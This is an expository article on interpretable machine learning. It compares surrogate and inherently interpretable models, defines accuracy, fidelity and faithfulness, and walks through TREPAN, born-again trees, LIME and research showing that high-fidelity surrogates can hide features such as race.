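# Interpretable Models, Opaque Models and the Choice of a Proxy for Interpretability

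## Two ways to use a simple model, and three things to measure

Interpretable machine learning deals with models people can understand. A model is a rule that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as "approve" or "refuse". Software fits the rule to past examples. Some models fit on a page, and a person can work through them by hand. Others contain thousands or billions of numbers, and a person who reads every number still cannot tell why one applicant got a loan and another did not.

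A lender who wants a readable model can use a simple model instead of an opaque one, or keep the opaque model and fit a simple one to its outputs as an explanation. These two uses require different measurements, and researchers have often confused them.

### A tree, a forest and a network

A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to an output. Here is an invented one for loans, with three questions:

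- Has the applicant missed a loan payment in the past two years?
  - If yes: is the applicant's debt below 20 percent of yearly income? Yes: approve. No: refuse.
  - If no: is the requested loan larger than half of yearly income? Yes: refuse. No: approve.

For an applicant who missed a payment last year and owes 30 percent of a year's income, the answers are "yes" and "no", and the tree outputs "refuse". The end points of a tree are its leaves, and its depth is the number of questions on the longest path from the top to a leaf. This tree has four leaves, and its depth is 2 because no applicant faces more than two of the three questions.

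Each extra level of yes/no questions can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth 20 can have over a million leaves, although any single applicant passes through at most 20 questions. On these grounds, Lipton (2016) suggested in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that being able to follow a model may mean either tracing one case through it or understanding the whole model.

A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, often hundreds, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. A neural network passes the input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, puts the sum through a simple curve and passes the result to the next layer. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, used a model of each type in experiments on explanation. Both models were tiny by current standards, but neither was readable.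 The forest had 100 trees, and the network had two layers of 50 units, or about 2,750 adjustable numbers for a problem with only two input features.

Models like these are called opaque models, or black boxes, because they are too large or tangled for a person to follow. An inherently interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a small tree, a short list of if-then rules or a weighted sum of a few features, so a person can read off how it reaches each output. Much of this interpretability comes from the limit on size. Lipton argued that a deep enough tree or a long enough rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

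### Replacing an opaque model or explaining it

Some lenders run the simple model itself. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Lipton cites a 2011 technical report in which the company gives interpretability as a reason for the choice. This approach can reduce accuracy. A restricted form leaves fewer candidate models, and Murdoch, Singh and colleagues point out in *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) that the best of them may predict poorly when the real pattern is complicated. In exchange, the lender gets an exact description of how decisions are made. If the model is a decision tree, for example, the printed tree is also the program that issues the decisions.

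A lender who keeps a neural network can instead run it on many applications and train a tree to predict its outputs, rather than whether borrowers repaid. A simple model trained this way is called a surrogate. The lender loses no accuracy, because the network still makes the decisions, but the tree may misdescribe the network. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2022) note in *Explaining Any ML Model?* that simpler surrogates will generally match the original less well. In a toy example in *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021), by Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, a tree of depth 5 with seven leaves matched an opaque model on 92 percent of the points in a grid.

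### Accuracy and fidelity

Write $f$ for the opaque model, $g$ for the simple one, and $y(x)$ for the true answer on input $x$. Let $D$ be a distribution over inputs, meaning a statement of which inputs count and how often each turns up. Then

$$\text{accuracy}_D(g) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,g(x) = y(x)\,]$$

$$\text{fidelity}_D(g, f) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,g(x) = f(x)\,]$$

Accuracy is how well a model's outputs match what actually happened, and fidelity is how well a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it imitates. Suppose the loan tree above is a surrogate for a network, and the lender tests both on ten past borrowers. All ten received loans under an older policy, so the lender knows who repaid. The right output is "approve" for those who repaid and "refuse" for those who defaulted.

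| Borrower | Missed payment | Debt (% of income) | Loan (% of income) | Tree | Network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 10 | 30 | Approve | Approve | Repaid |
| 2 | No | 35 | 20 | Approve | Approve | Repaid |
| 3 | No | 15 | 45 | Approve | Approve | Defaulted |
| 4 | No | 50 | 40 | Approve | Refuse | Defaulted |
| 5 | No | 20 | 70 | Refuse | Refuse | Defaulted |
| 6 | No | 5 | 60 | Refuse | Refuse | Repaid |
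| 7 | Yes | 10 | 25 | Approve | Approve | Repaid |
| 8 | Yes | 15 | 40 | Approve | Approve | Repaid |
| 9 | Yes | 30 | 20 | Refuse | Refuse | Defaulted |
| 10 | Yes | 45 | 55 | Refuse | Refuse | Defaulted |

The tree and the network agree on nine borrowers out of ten, so fidelity is 90 percent. The network is right about eight borrowers and the tree about seven. They disagree on borrower 4, who has a clean record but owes half a year's income, because the tree doesn't check debt on that branch. If borrower 4 had repaid, the tree would have been right about eight borrowers and the network about seven, but fidelity would still be 90 percent. Borrowers 3 and 6 raise fidelity because the models agree on them, even though both are wrong. Burger makes the same point more generally, that a surrogate can faithfully reproduce its target's errors, so fidelity and accuracy need separate tests.

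Accuracy and fidelity constrain each other. The gap in accuracy between two models cannot exceed the share of cases on which they disagree. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two models with accuracies of 55 and 95 percent, which can agree on at most 60 percent of cases. Models with accuracies of 75 and 95 percent must agree on at least 70 percent, even if they were trained independently. Part of any fidelity score therefore follows from accuracy alone, so a high score is weak evidence that a surrogate has picked up anything peculiar to the model it copies.

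When outputs are numerical, a surrogate can match the model much better than it matches the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate's R², the share of variation it accounts for, was 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network's R² against the costs was 0.87. An ordinary linear model fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78, so it would have been a better choice than the surrogate for predicting them.

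*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) shows why nobody can in general maximise both accuracy and fidelity. Under the standard checklist at the time, rules drawn from a neural network had to have both, and also be consistent and comprehensible. But the network wrongly approves borrower 3, so a person adjusting the tree for this case must choose between approval, which preserves fidelity, and refusal, which gains accuracy. The same choice comes up wherever the network errs. If the network is wrong on 5 percent of cases, a perfect copy is also wrong on 5 percent, and a perfectly accurate tree has a fidelity of 95 percent. The conflict is therefore only as large as the network's error rate.

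Zhou concluded that people who want a replacement should ignore fidelity, and people who want an explanation should ignore accuracy. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, agreed, and added that a surrogate more accurate than its target is a bad result for someone seeking an explanation, because it can hide the target's weaknesses. That seems right as advice on what to train for, but it may still be worth reporting both measures, since a lender who finds that the surrogate is more accurate than the network has learned that the network may not be worth keeping.

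Bewley also describes earlier experiments with trees fitted to car-driving programs. The largest trees matched the original programs on more than 99.9 percent of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A driving program's actions determine which situations it meets next, so a tree that departs from the original a few times can end up in situations the test set hardly covers.

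### Fidelity over which inputs?

A fidelity score means little without its distribution $D$. Burger fitted surrogates around 50 chosen points, each meant to describe the small network only near its point. The surrogates matched the network less closely there than over the whole sampled neighbourhood. The average squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.1094 close to the point and 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, or typical gaps of roughly 33 and 23 percentage points. These were hard cases, since Burger picked points where the network was almost evenly split between two answers.

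*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for LIME, a widely used method that fits a small linear surrogate around one input. The paper compared LIME with a rival method on 16 benchmarks. LIME had better average fidelity over the neighbourhood, but among inputs that shared the feature values highlighted in its explanation, it did worse than the rival on 15 benchmarks and tied on the other.

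The test inputs may also be impossible, because many methods create them by adding random noise to real records. When Burger did this with American census data, about 73 percent of the artificial records broke a physical constraint, for instance by having a negative capital gain. A surrogate could score well on such records, and a lender could still learn nothing from it about real applicants.

### Faithfulness

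Two programs can give the same outputs but compute them differently. To sum the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, one program might add them one at a time and another might calculate $n(n+1)/2$. Each has perfect fidelity to the other, but a description of how one works would be false of the other. Faithfulness is stricter than fidelity because it requires a description to match how a model computes its outputs as well as the outputs themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

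Low fidelity counts against faithfulness, because a description that gives different outputs cannot be a correct account of the computation. High fidelity is much weaker evidence for faithfulness, because it shows that the reasoning matches only if we assume that models with the same predictions use the same reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the work they surveyed relied on this assumption, but the summing programs are a counterexample to it.

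The difference matters legally in lending, because American creditors who refuse a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). Suppose the network in the table never uses missed payments and relies instead on the age of the applicant's accounts, which happens to correlate with missed payments among these borrowers. The tree would still have 90 percent fidelity, but a refusal letter based on it would give false reasons.

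*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of this kind of split in real models. The researchers compared eleven language models, pair by pair, on yes/no questions about short passages. They measured how well one model's leaning towards "yes" or "no" predicted the other's, and how well the effects matched when they deleted one sentence at a time. The median R² was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the deletions, so models that gave the same answer often differed in which sentences mattered to it. The gap narrowed once the researchers took account of the correct answer, and it reversed on questions that both models got right, which suggests that some of the agreement on answers came from both models being correct.

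Faithfulness is also harder to score than fidelity. One test keeps only the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Another deletes those words and checks whether the output changes. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and they conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement that each user has to fill in.

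The three quantities are even easier to confuse because authors use "faithful" for all of them. Murdoch and colleagues ask that an interpretation be faithful to the process under study, which they take to cover both the model's fit to the data and the explanation's fit to the model. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists plain output agreement as "Output Faithfulness". Poyiadzi and colleagues use "fidelity" and "accuracy" interchangeably for agreement with the opaque model. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as an error, so lower is better. The safest way to read a reported score is to check which two things it compares.

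### The trade between disagreement and complexity

Most methods for fitting a surrogate are versions of one optimisation problem:

$$\min_{g \in G}\; \text{disagreement}_D(f, g) + \lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

Here $G$ is a family of simple models, such as decision trees, and disagreement can be one minus fidelity. The term $\Omega(g)$ measures the complexity of $g$, and $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement a person will accept to avoid one more unit of complexity. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wrote the objective in nearly this form, with inputs near the case being explained counting for more. They suggested measuring a tree's complexity by its depth and a linear model's by its number of non-zero weights. If the simple model will replace the opaque one, the objective is the same but with the true answers in place of $f$.

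Suppose that a four-leaf tree disagrees with the network on 10 percent of cases and a twelve-leaf tree on 4 percent, and let $\Omega$ be the number of leaves. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the small tree's total is 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 and the large tree's is 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16, so the small tree is preferred. At $\lambda = 0.005$, the totals are 0.12 and 0.10, so the large tree is preferred. The data do not determine which $\lambda$ is right. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that a user can set a hard limit instead of a penalty, for example by asking for the best linear model with at most a fixed number of non-zero weights.

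The complexity term is a proxy for what a person can understand, which the formula leaves out. Ribeiro and colleagues call $\Omega$ a measure of complexity "as opposed to interpretability". Renftle and colleagues observe that complexity has no universal definition either, and that a low count does not always help. Their example is a spam filter that relies on a single number, computed from the text of each email by some statistical procedure. The filter is extremely simple, but a user who does not know what the number means learns nothing from it. A loan tree built on such numbers would have the same depth, leaves and penalty as the one about missed payments.

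## Extracting a decision tree from an opaque model

A lender who fits a surrogate tree to a neural network soon runs short of past applications. Five levels of yes/no questions divide 400 applications into as many as 32 groups of about a dozen each, which is too few to tell which question should come next. But the network gives an output for any application, so the lender can invent applications and use the network to label as many as the tree needs.

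### Growing a tree from queries

Craven and Shavlik introduced an early method of this kind, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, a conference paper from the mid-1990s. TREPAN only needs to be able to run the network, so it would work on other opaque models too. It builds a tree as follows:

1. Run the network on every training example and record the outputs. These replace the true answers from here on.
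2. Start with a single leaf. Once there are several leaves, pick the one with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity here covers only those inputs.
3. Collect at least 1,000 examples for that leaf. If too few training examples arrive there, invent more that fit the answers on the path to the leaf, and run the network on them.
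4. Split the leaf with the question that best separates the network's outputs.
5. Repeat from step 2. Leave a leaf alone once the samples show, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 95 percent of inputs there get the same output. Stop altogether at 15 questions.

The product in step 2 is the share of all inputs that reach the leaf and get a different output from the tree than from the network. Suppose 30 percent of applications reach one leaf, and the tree matches the network on 80 percent of them. That leaf scores 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. If 5 percent reach another leaf and the tree matches the network on 50 percent of them, that leaf scores 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025. TREPAN therefore splits the first leaf, even though the tree matches the network less often at the second.

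A single TREPAN question can combine several conditions. It might test whether at least two of these hold: a missed payment, debt above 40 percent of income, and an account less than a year old. Such questions keep the tree short but make each step harder to read. On a task about DNA that codes for proteins, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for an ordinary method's trees, but those 10 questions contained 36 conditions in total. Craven and Shavlik used both counts as proxies for comprehensibility, which they called "problematic to measure".

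They tested the method on four tasks. The last column of this table shows how often two models with the accuracies of the network and the TREPAN tree would agree on a yes/no task if their errors were unrelated.

| Task | Network accuracy (%) | Ordinary tree accuracy (%) | TREPAN tree accuracy (%) | TREPAN fidelity (%) | Agreement with unrelated errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 72 |
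| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 81 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 87 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 84 |

The heart disease tree clearly learned much of the network's own behaviour, including its errors. The promoter tree's fidelity is only about five points higher than it would be if the tree's errors were unrelated to the network's, so it is little evidence of whether the tree learned anything specific to that network.

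TREPAN's trees were also more accurate than the ordinary trees on all four tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters. This is probably because TREPAN can use the network to get more examples. An ordinary tree has fewer and fewer examples at each level, so its lower questions are often poorly chosen.

### Sampling where the data run thin

The invented examples may not look like real ones. TREPAN draws each feature separately, according to how often its values occur in the training data, so it could produce an 18-year-old applicant with a 30-year-old bank account. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) instead draws examples from a mixture of Gaussians. Each Gaussian is a cloud of points, densest at its center, in which the features vary independently, but several clouds in different places can roughly follow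 the correlations in the data.

Their algorithm starts from a single leaf and chooses questions by Gini impurity, a standard measure of how mixed the outputs at a leaf are. If $p_y$ is the share of examples at the leaf with output $y$, then

$$\text{impurity} = 1 - \sum_y p_y^2$$

Suppose the network refuses 60 of the 100 applicants at a leaf and approves 40. The impurity is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48. A question about missed payments sends 50 applicants each way, with 45 refusals on one side and 15 on the other. The two new impurities are 0.18 and 0.42, which average 0.30, so the question has a gain of 0.18. The algorithm finds the best question for every leaf, weights its gain by the share of inputs that reach the leaf, and makes the split with the largest weighted gain. It repeats this until the tree reaches the size the user set. The method is greedy, meaning that it makes the best split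 available at each step and never revises an earlier one.

Bastani and colleagues' main addition is to sample directly inside each leaf, so that a deep leaf gets as many examples as a shallow one. Breiman and Shang, who coined the term "born-again tree" in 1996, also generated new examples for a tree, but they discarded any that did not reach the leaf in question. If one input in a thousand reaches a leaf, their method needs about a million inputs to keep a thousand. Bastani and colleagues instead use the questions on the path to a leaf, which set upper or lower limits on some features, for example "age above 50". Their algorithm works out how much of each Gaussian lies within the limits, picks a Gaussian in proportion to that amount, and draws each feature from the permitted part of its bell curve.

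Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples per leaf grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree that the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. More sampling therefore removes errors due to chance, but it does not help if the tree's size limit is too small for the model. *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, a later version of the work by Bastani, Bastani and Kim, also proves that with yes/no features a large enough tree will, with high probability, copy any model exactly. Such a tree may need a separate leaf for every combination of answers, which would be roughly $10^{115}$ leaves for 382 yes/no features, about the number in their medical data. Participants in their user studies struggled with trees of more than 32 leaves.

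The medical data came from the records of 578 patients of one healthcare provider, and the opaque model was a random forest that predicted type II diabetes. The researchers measured fidelity on real, held-out patients as the chance that a surrogate ranks a random patient the forest classifies as high-risk above one it classifies as low-risk, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The extracted tree scored 0.94, while a rule list and an ordinary tree scored between 0.85 and 0.87. In the 2017 paper, the method also beat ordinary trees in all twelve additional comparisons, which included both forests and neural networks, but the margins varied. On a fidelity measure that runs from 0 to 1, the extracted tree scored 0.900 and the ordinary tree 0.818 for a prostate cancer forest. For a skin disease forest, they scored 0.970 and 0.967.

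An extracted tree can have high fidelity and still vary between runs. The researchers extracted ten trees for the diabetes task and compared them node by node. With 2,000 samples per leaf, 52 percent of corresponding nodes had the same question, compared with 22 percent for Breiman and Shang's method. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67 and 25 percent. A third of the questions still differed between runs of the better method, so a feature's appearance near the bottom of one tree is weak evidence that it is a reason for the forest's prediction.

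To test whether people could follow the trees, the researchers asked 46 graduate students with some background in machine learning a set of matched questions. The students had to give the output for a particular patient or identify which group of patients a feature mattered for. They did better with the extracted tree than with the rule list, although the tree was much larger. On one pair of questions about patients who take arthritis medication, 91 percent answered correctly from the tree and 65 percent from the rule list. In a rule list, the first rule that fits a case determines the output, but many students went on to apply later rules. On a second task, about a program that balances a pole on a moving cart, the difference was not statistically significant.

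Understanding the surrogate is useful only if its answers hold for the forest. The researchers checked the answers to four of the five diabetes questions against the forest. The tree's answers were correct for the forest on all four questions, and the rule list's answers were correct on three.

### Copying a forest exactly

A single tree can give the same output as a forest on every possible input. Each tree in a forest compares features with fixed thresholds. Suppose a forest for loans uses thresholds of 20 and 40 percent for debt and 50 percent for loan size. These thresholds divide the space of applications into 3 × 2 = 6 boxes, and the forest's output cannot change within a box. A tree that puts every box in a leaf with the forest's output for that box is therefore an exact copy. Finding a small one is hard because each added feature multiplies the number of boxes. Ten features with five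 thresholds each give $6^{10}$, or about 60 million boxes.

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, gave an algorithm that finds the smallest exact copy. Let $R$ be a rectangular block of boxes and $\Phi(R)$ the smallest depth of a tree that copies the forest on it. If the forest gives one output throughout $R$, then $\Phi(R) = 0$. Otherwise

$$\Phi(R) = \min_{\text{splits of } R}\; \bigl(1 + \max\{\Phi(R_{\text{left}}),\, \Phi(R_{\text{right}})\}\bigr)$$

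The algorithm tries possible first splits, solves the two smaller blocks that each split leaves, and stores every solution for reuse. It also skips many splits that are provably no better than one it has already tried. A variant minimises the number of leaves instead.

The best copy is never deeper than the sum of the depths of the forest's trees, because a copy of that depth can be built by attaching the second tree to every leaf of the first, the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, then counting the votes at each final leaf. For ten trees of depth 3, the limit is 30. In experiments with forests of this size on six datasets, the best copies had an average depth of 9.3.

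The number of leaves varied much more, as three of the datasets show:

| Data | Leaves in the whole forest | Exact copy, smallest depth | Exact copy, fewest leaves | Smallest-depth copy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| FICO credit data | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| HTRU2 (pulsar signals) | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Average of all six | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

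For the pulsar data, the exact copy is smaller than the forest and easy to read. For the breast cancer data, it has at least 890 leaves, too many for anyone to take in as a whole. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) also notes that a born-again tree can grow too large to interpret. These forests were also very small, whereas practitioners often use hundreds of deeper trees.

Many of the leaves cover inputs that never occur, such as a pregnant man. The forest still has an output for those inputs, and an exact copy must reproduce it. When Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had training examples on only one side, the trees shrank to 33 leaves on average and accuracy fell only from 80.4 to 80.3 percent (last column). But the pruned trees are no longer guaranteed to match the forest. Readers usually care most about inputs that can occur, so pruning seems worthwhile,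 provided that the training data cover the cases the model will later be used on.

Finding the smallest copy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Even checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard. The proof uses 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether any assignment satisfies all $m$ clauses of a logical formula, where each clause needs at least one of three conditions to hold. For any such formula, we can build a forest with one small tree per clause, which outputs "yes" if its clause holds, and $m - 1$ trees that always output "no". The "yes" votes win only when all $m$ clauses hold. A single leaf that outputs "no" is therefore an exact copy of the forest if and only if no assignment satisfies the formula, so a fast general test for exact copies would also solve 3-SAT.

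In practice, computing time depended mostly on the number of features and grew exponentially with it. On average, the smallest-depth copies took about 7 seconds and the copies with the fewest leaves took almost 4 minutes. The latter took 23 minutes for the breast cancer dataset, which has only nine features. A faster version guarantees an exact copy but not the smallest one. It averaged 0.28 seconds, and its trees had about 20 percent more leaves than the minimum. It also handled a dataset with 50 features and over 130,000 examples in under a minute. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that a problem can be NP-hard and still be solvable at useful sizes, and point to decades of steady improvement in optimisation software. For the lender, the size of the exact copy may well be a more serious obstacle than computing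 time.

### Copying a model near one input

If no readable tree matches the whole model, a surrogate can aim to match it near a single input. LIME, the method from *Why Should I Trust You?*, works this way. A refused applicant, for example, may not care how the model classifies everyone else.

The method first describes the input in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of an image. It creates thousands of variants by removing parts at random and runs the opaque model on each one. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, with at most a fixed number of non-zero weights, and counts variants close to the original more heavily. If $x$ is the original and $z$ a variant, the linear model $g$ minimises

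$$\sum_{z} \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The weights of $g$ are the explanation. A large positive weight on a word means that, among the variants, the word's presence went with a higher output.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy. For one post, the words with the largest weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The accuracy score did not reveal this problem. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

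A local explanation depends on how large a neighbourhood $\sigma$ takes in. Suppose a model's output is $x^3 - x$ and the input to explain is $x = 0$. The best straight line over the range from −0.5 to 0.5 has a slope of −0.85, so an increase in $x$ appears to lower the output. Over the range from −2 to 2, the best slope is +1.4, and an increase appears to raise it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) uses a similar curve to show that local surrogates can lead to opposite advice about the same case, and describes a trade-off between the quality of the approximation, its simplicity and the size of the region where it holds. LIME's explanations also vary by chance, because it fits its line to a random sample of variants. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts this sampling among the sources of uncertainty that users of LIME tend to overlook.

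The straight line can also be the wrong shape close to the input. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, applied LIME to a photograph that a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83 percent probability. The two most important patches had weights of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first patch visible the probability was 77 percent, and with both it was 81 percent, so the second patch added 4 points where its weight implied 30. Either patch may have been nearly enough by itself, which a sum of separate effects cannot express. Sokol and Flach fit small trees instead of lines. The photograph's 11 patches can be visible or hidden in only 2,048 combinations, so a large enough tree can match the network on all of them.

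### What a fidelity score can hide

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, says she thinks it is a mistake to explain opaque models with surrogates when the stakes are high. She argues that a surrogate that always agreed with the original model would make the original unnecessary. If the surrogate agrees only 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect, and Rudin concludes that users can trust neither the explanations nor the original model.

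Born-again trees support the first half of this argument. A lender with the credit forest in the table above could run the 39-leaf copy and delete the forest. The second half seems too strong for decisions about individuals. When an applicant asks about a refusal, the lender can run both models on the application and see whether they agree. In the loan example from the previous section, this check would have revealed the disagreement over borrower 4, whom the tree approved and the network refused. The objection is stronger when someone uses a surrogate to judge a model before deployment, because nobody yet knows which future cases will be in the tenth that the surrogate gets wrong.

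Rudin also objects that a surrogate can match the original model's outputs while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is a trade secret. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after adjusting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

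An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose a risk score depends only on age, and is 9 points at age 20, 3 points at 40 and 3 points at 60. One group has equal numbers of people aged 20 and 60, and another has only people aged 40. Both groups have an average age of 40, but their average scores are 6 and 3. A linear model with terms for age and group then gives the first group 3 extra points, although the score does not depend on group. A straight line cannot fit the bend in the age effect, so the group term makes up the difference.

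This does not show that COMPAS is fair, because a score can leave out race and still treat racial groups very differently. Without the formula, outsiders also cannot determine which features the score uses. Rudin makes the narrower point that ProPublica's model summarised the scores but could not show how the program computed them, and suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. Rudin prefers using an interpretable model from the start, but the case for doing so depends partly on how much accuracy would be lost.

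A surrogate can also hide a feature that the model uses. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) set out to build explanations that hid features in this way. They had data on about 32,000 defendants whom American courts had released on bail, and they asked 47 law students which features a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted it to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court, and they ruled out race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite. The model was a readable set of rules, so the researchers could also show it to people directly and ask whether they trusted it.

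Three surrogates for the model had almost the same fidelity but used different features. Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court history | Fidelity (%) | Would trust the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100 | 9.1 |
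| Surrogate 1 | No | No | 97.3 | 70 |
| Surrogate 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9 | 10 |
| Surrogate 3 | No | Yes | 98.2 | 88 |

Each percentage comes from about ten people, so the exact values mean little, but the gap between 10 and 88 percent is too large to be chance. The researchers had also warned participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Fidelity gave almost no protection against being misled, since the surrogate that revealed race and gender scored only 0.7 percentage points higher than the most misleading one, a difference few people would notice in a report.

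Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can still mislead. In their construction, a permitted feature $x_1$ and a forbidden feature $x_2$ always have the same value in the data. The model outputs 1 when $x_2 \ge 0$, and the surrogate outputs 1 when $x_1 \ge 0$. They agree on every case that occurs, but the surrogate doesn't show that the model uses the forbidden feature. Although real features are rarely identical, the misleading surrogates work for the same reason. If a person's other features nearly determine race, a surrogate can leave out race and lose very little fidelity.

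The researchers designed these surrogates to deceive. A method without that aim would not deliberately leave out race, but it could still omit it. The usual objective rewards small surrogates that agree with the original model, so when two features carry the same information, the choice between them may come down to chance.

### Reporting where a surrogate holds

Defenders of surrogates can answer that scientists use approximate models all the time. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) compares surrogates to simplified models of physical systems, which are accurate within some range and may fail outside it. On this view, a surrogate is useful if people know its range. The paper adds that researchers in explainable AI generally avoid testing their approximations or fully describing where they hold. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues had already suggested a partial remedy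 by proposing to estimate how well each LIME explanation fits its own sample of variants and show the user the result.

For a tree, the natural way to report the range is leaf by leaf. A surrogate with 95 percent fidelity overall might match the network on 98 percent of the applications in most leaves but on only 68 percent in one leaf that receives a tenth of all applications. An applicant in that leaf should put much less weight on the tree's explanation, but couldn't tell this from the overall score. Reporting fidelity by leaf would take little extra work, because TREPAN already estimates each leaf's fidelity to decide which one to split next.

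An imperfect surrogate can still reveal a misleading pattern in the original model, as it did in the diabetes study by Bastani and colleagues. Three physicians who examined the extracted tree noticed that, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it rated those with a fungal nail infection or abdominal pain as low-risk and those with neither diagnosis as high-risk. The physicians knew of no medical reason for this. They suggested that patients with more diagnoses see their doctors more often, and that the doctors had already helped them lower their risk. The researchers confirmed that the forest had the same pattern. They then looked at 9,370 patients of other providers and found that, in this age and cholesterol group, people with no visits in the past year had a higher rate of diabetes than people with one visit. A hospital that used the forest to allocate preventive care might have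 withdrawn that care from patients who were low-risk only because they were receiving it.

The tree had a fidelity of 0.94. The researchers used it to decide where to look and then checked the forest and the data, so they did not have to assume the tree was right. This seems a better use of a surrogate than treating it as proof that a model is safe, as the law students did with the misleading explanations.

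Even when the range of inputs is stated, a surrogate can use different features from the model it explains, because the two models in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof agree wherever data exist. Telling such models apart requires testing inputs that do not occur, for instance by changing only a defendant's recorded race. If the output changes, the model uses race, even if the surrogate does not. In a follow-up with six students, Lakkaraju and Bastani let participants ask for further explanations of the bail model, including separate ones for each race and gender, and only one of the six still trusted it. Both checks require running the model freely, which outsiders cannot do with COMPAS while its owner keeps the program secret.

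## Why small trees and additive models cannot copy some functions

A surrogate can fail to copy the network because of its form, even if the lender uses the network to label unlimited examples. A small tree gives a single output in each of its few leaves. An additive model sums a separate effect for each feature, so debt has the same effect at every income.

### A diagonal boundary

Suppose a network takes two features as input, yearly income and the size of the requested loan, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It approves an application exactly when the rescaled income is larger than the rescaled loan. If we plot the loan on the horizontal axis and income on the vertical axis, the possible applications fill a square, and the boundary between approvals and refusals is the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Assume for now that applications are spread evenly over the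 square.

A tree that asks about one feature at a time cuts the square into rectangles, so it can follow the diagonal only with a staircase. Cut the square into $k$ vertical strips of equal width, and split each strip once, at the height where the diagonal crosses the strip's middle. The tree then has $2k$ leaves. In each strip it disagrees with the network on two small triangles, one on either side of the middle. The two short sides of each triangle have length $1/(2k)$, so its area is $1/(8k^2)$. There are $2k$ triangles in all:

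$$\text{disagreement} = 2k \times \frac{1}{8k^2} = \frac{1}{4k}$$

For a disagreement of 1 percent, $k$ is 25 and the tree has 50 leaves. For 0.1 percent, the tree has 500 leaves. The depth grows much more slowly, from 6 to 9.

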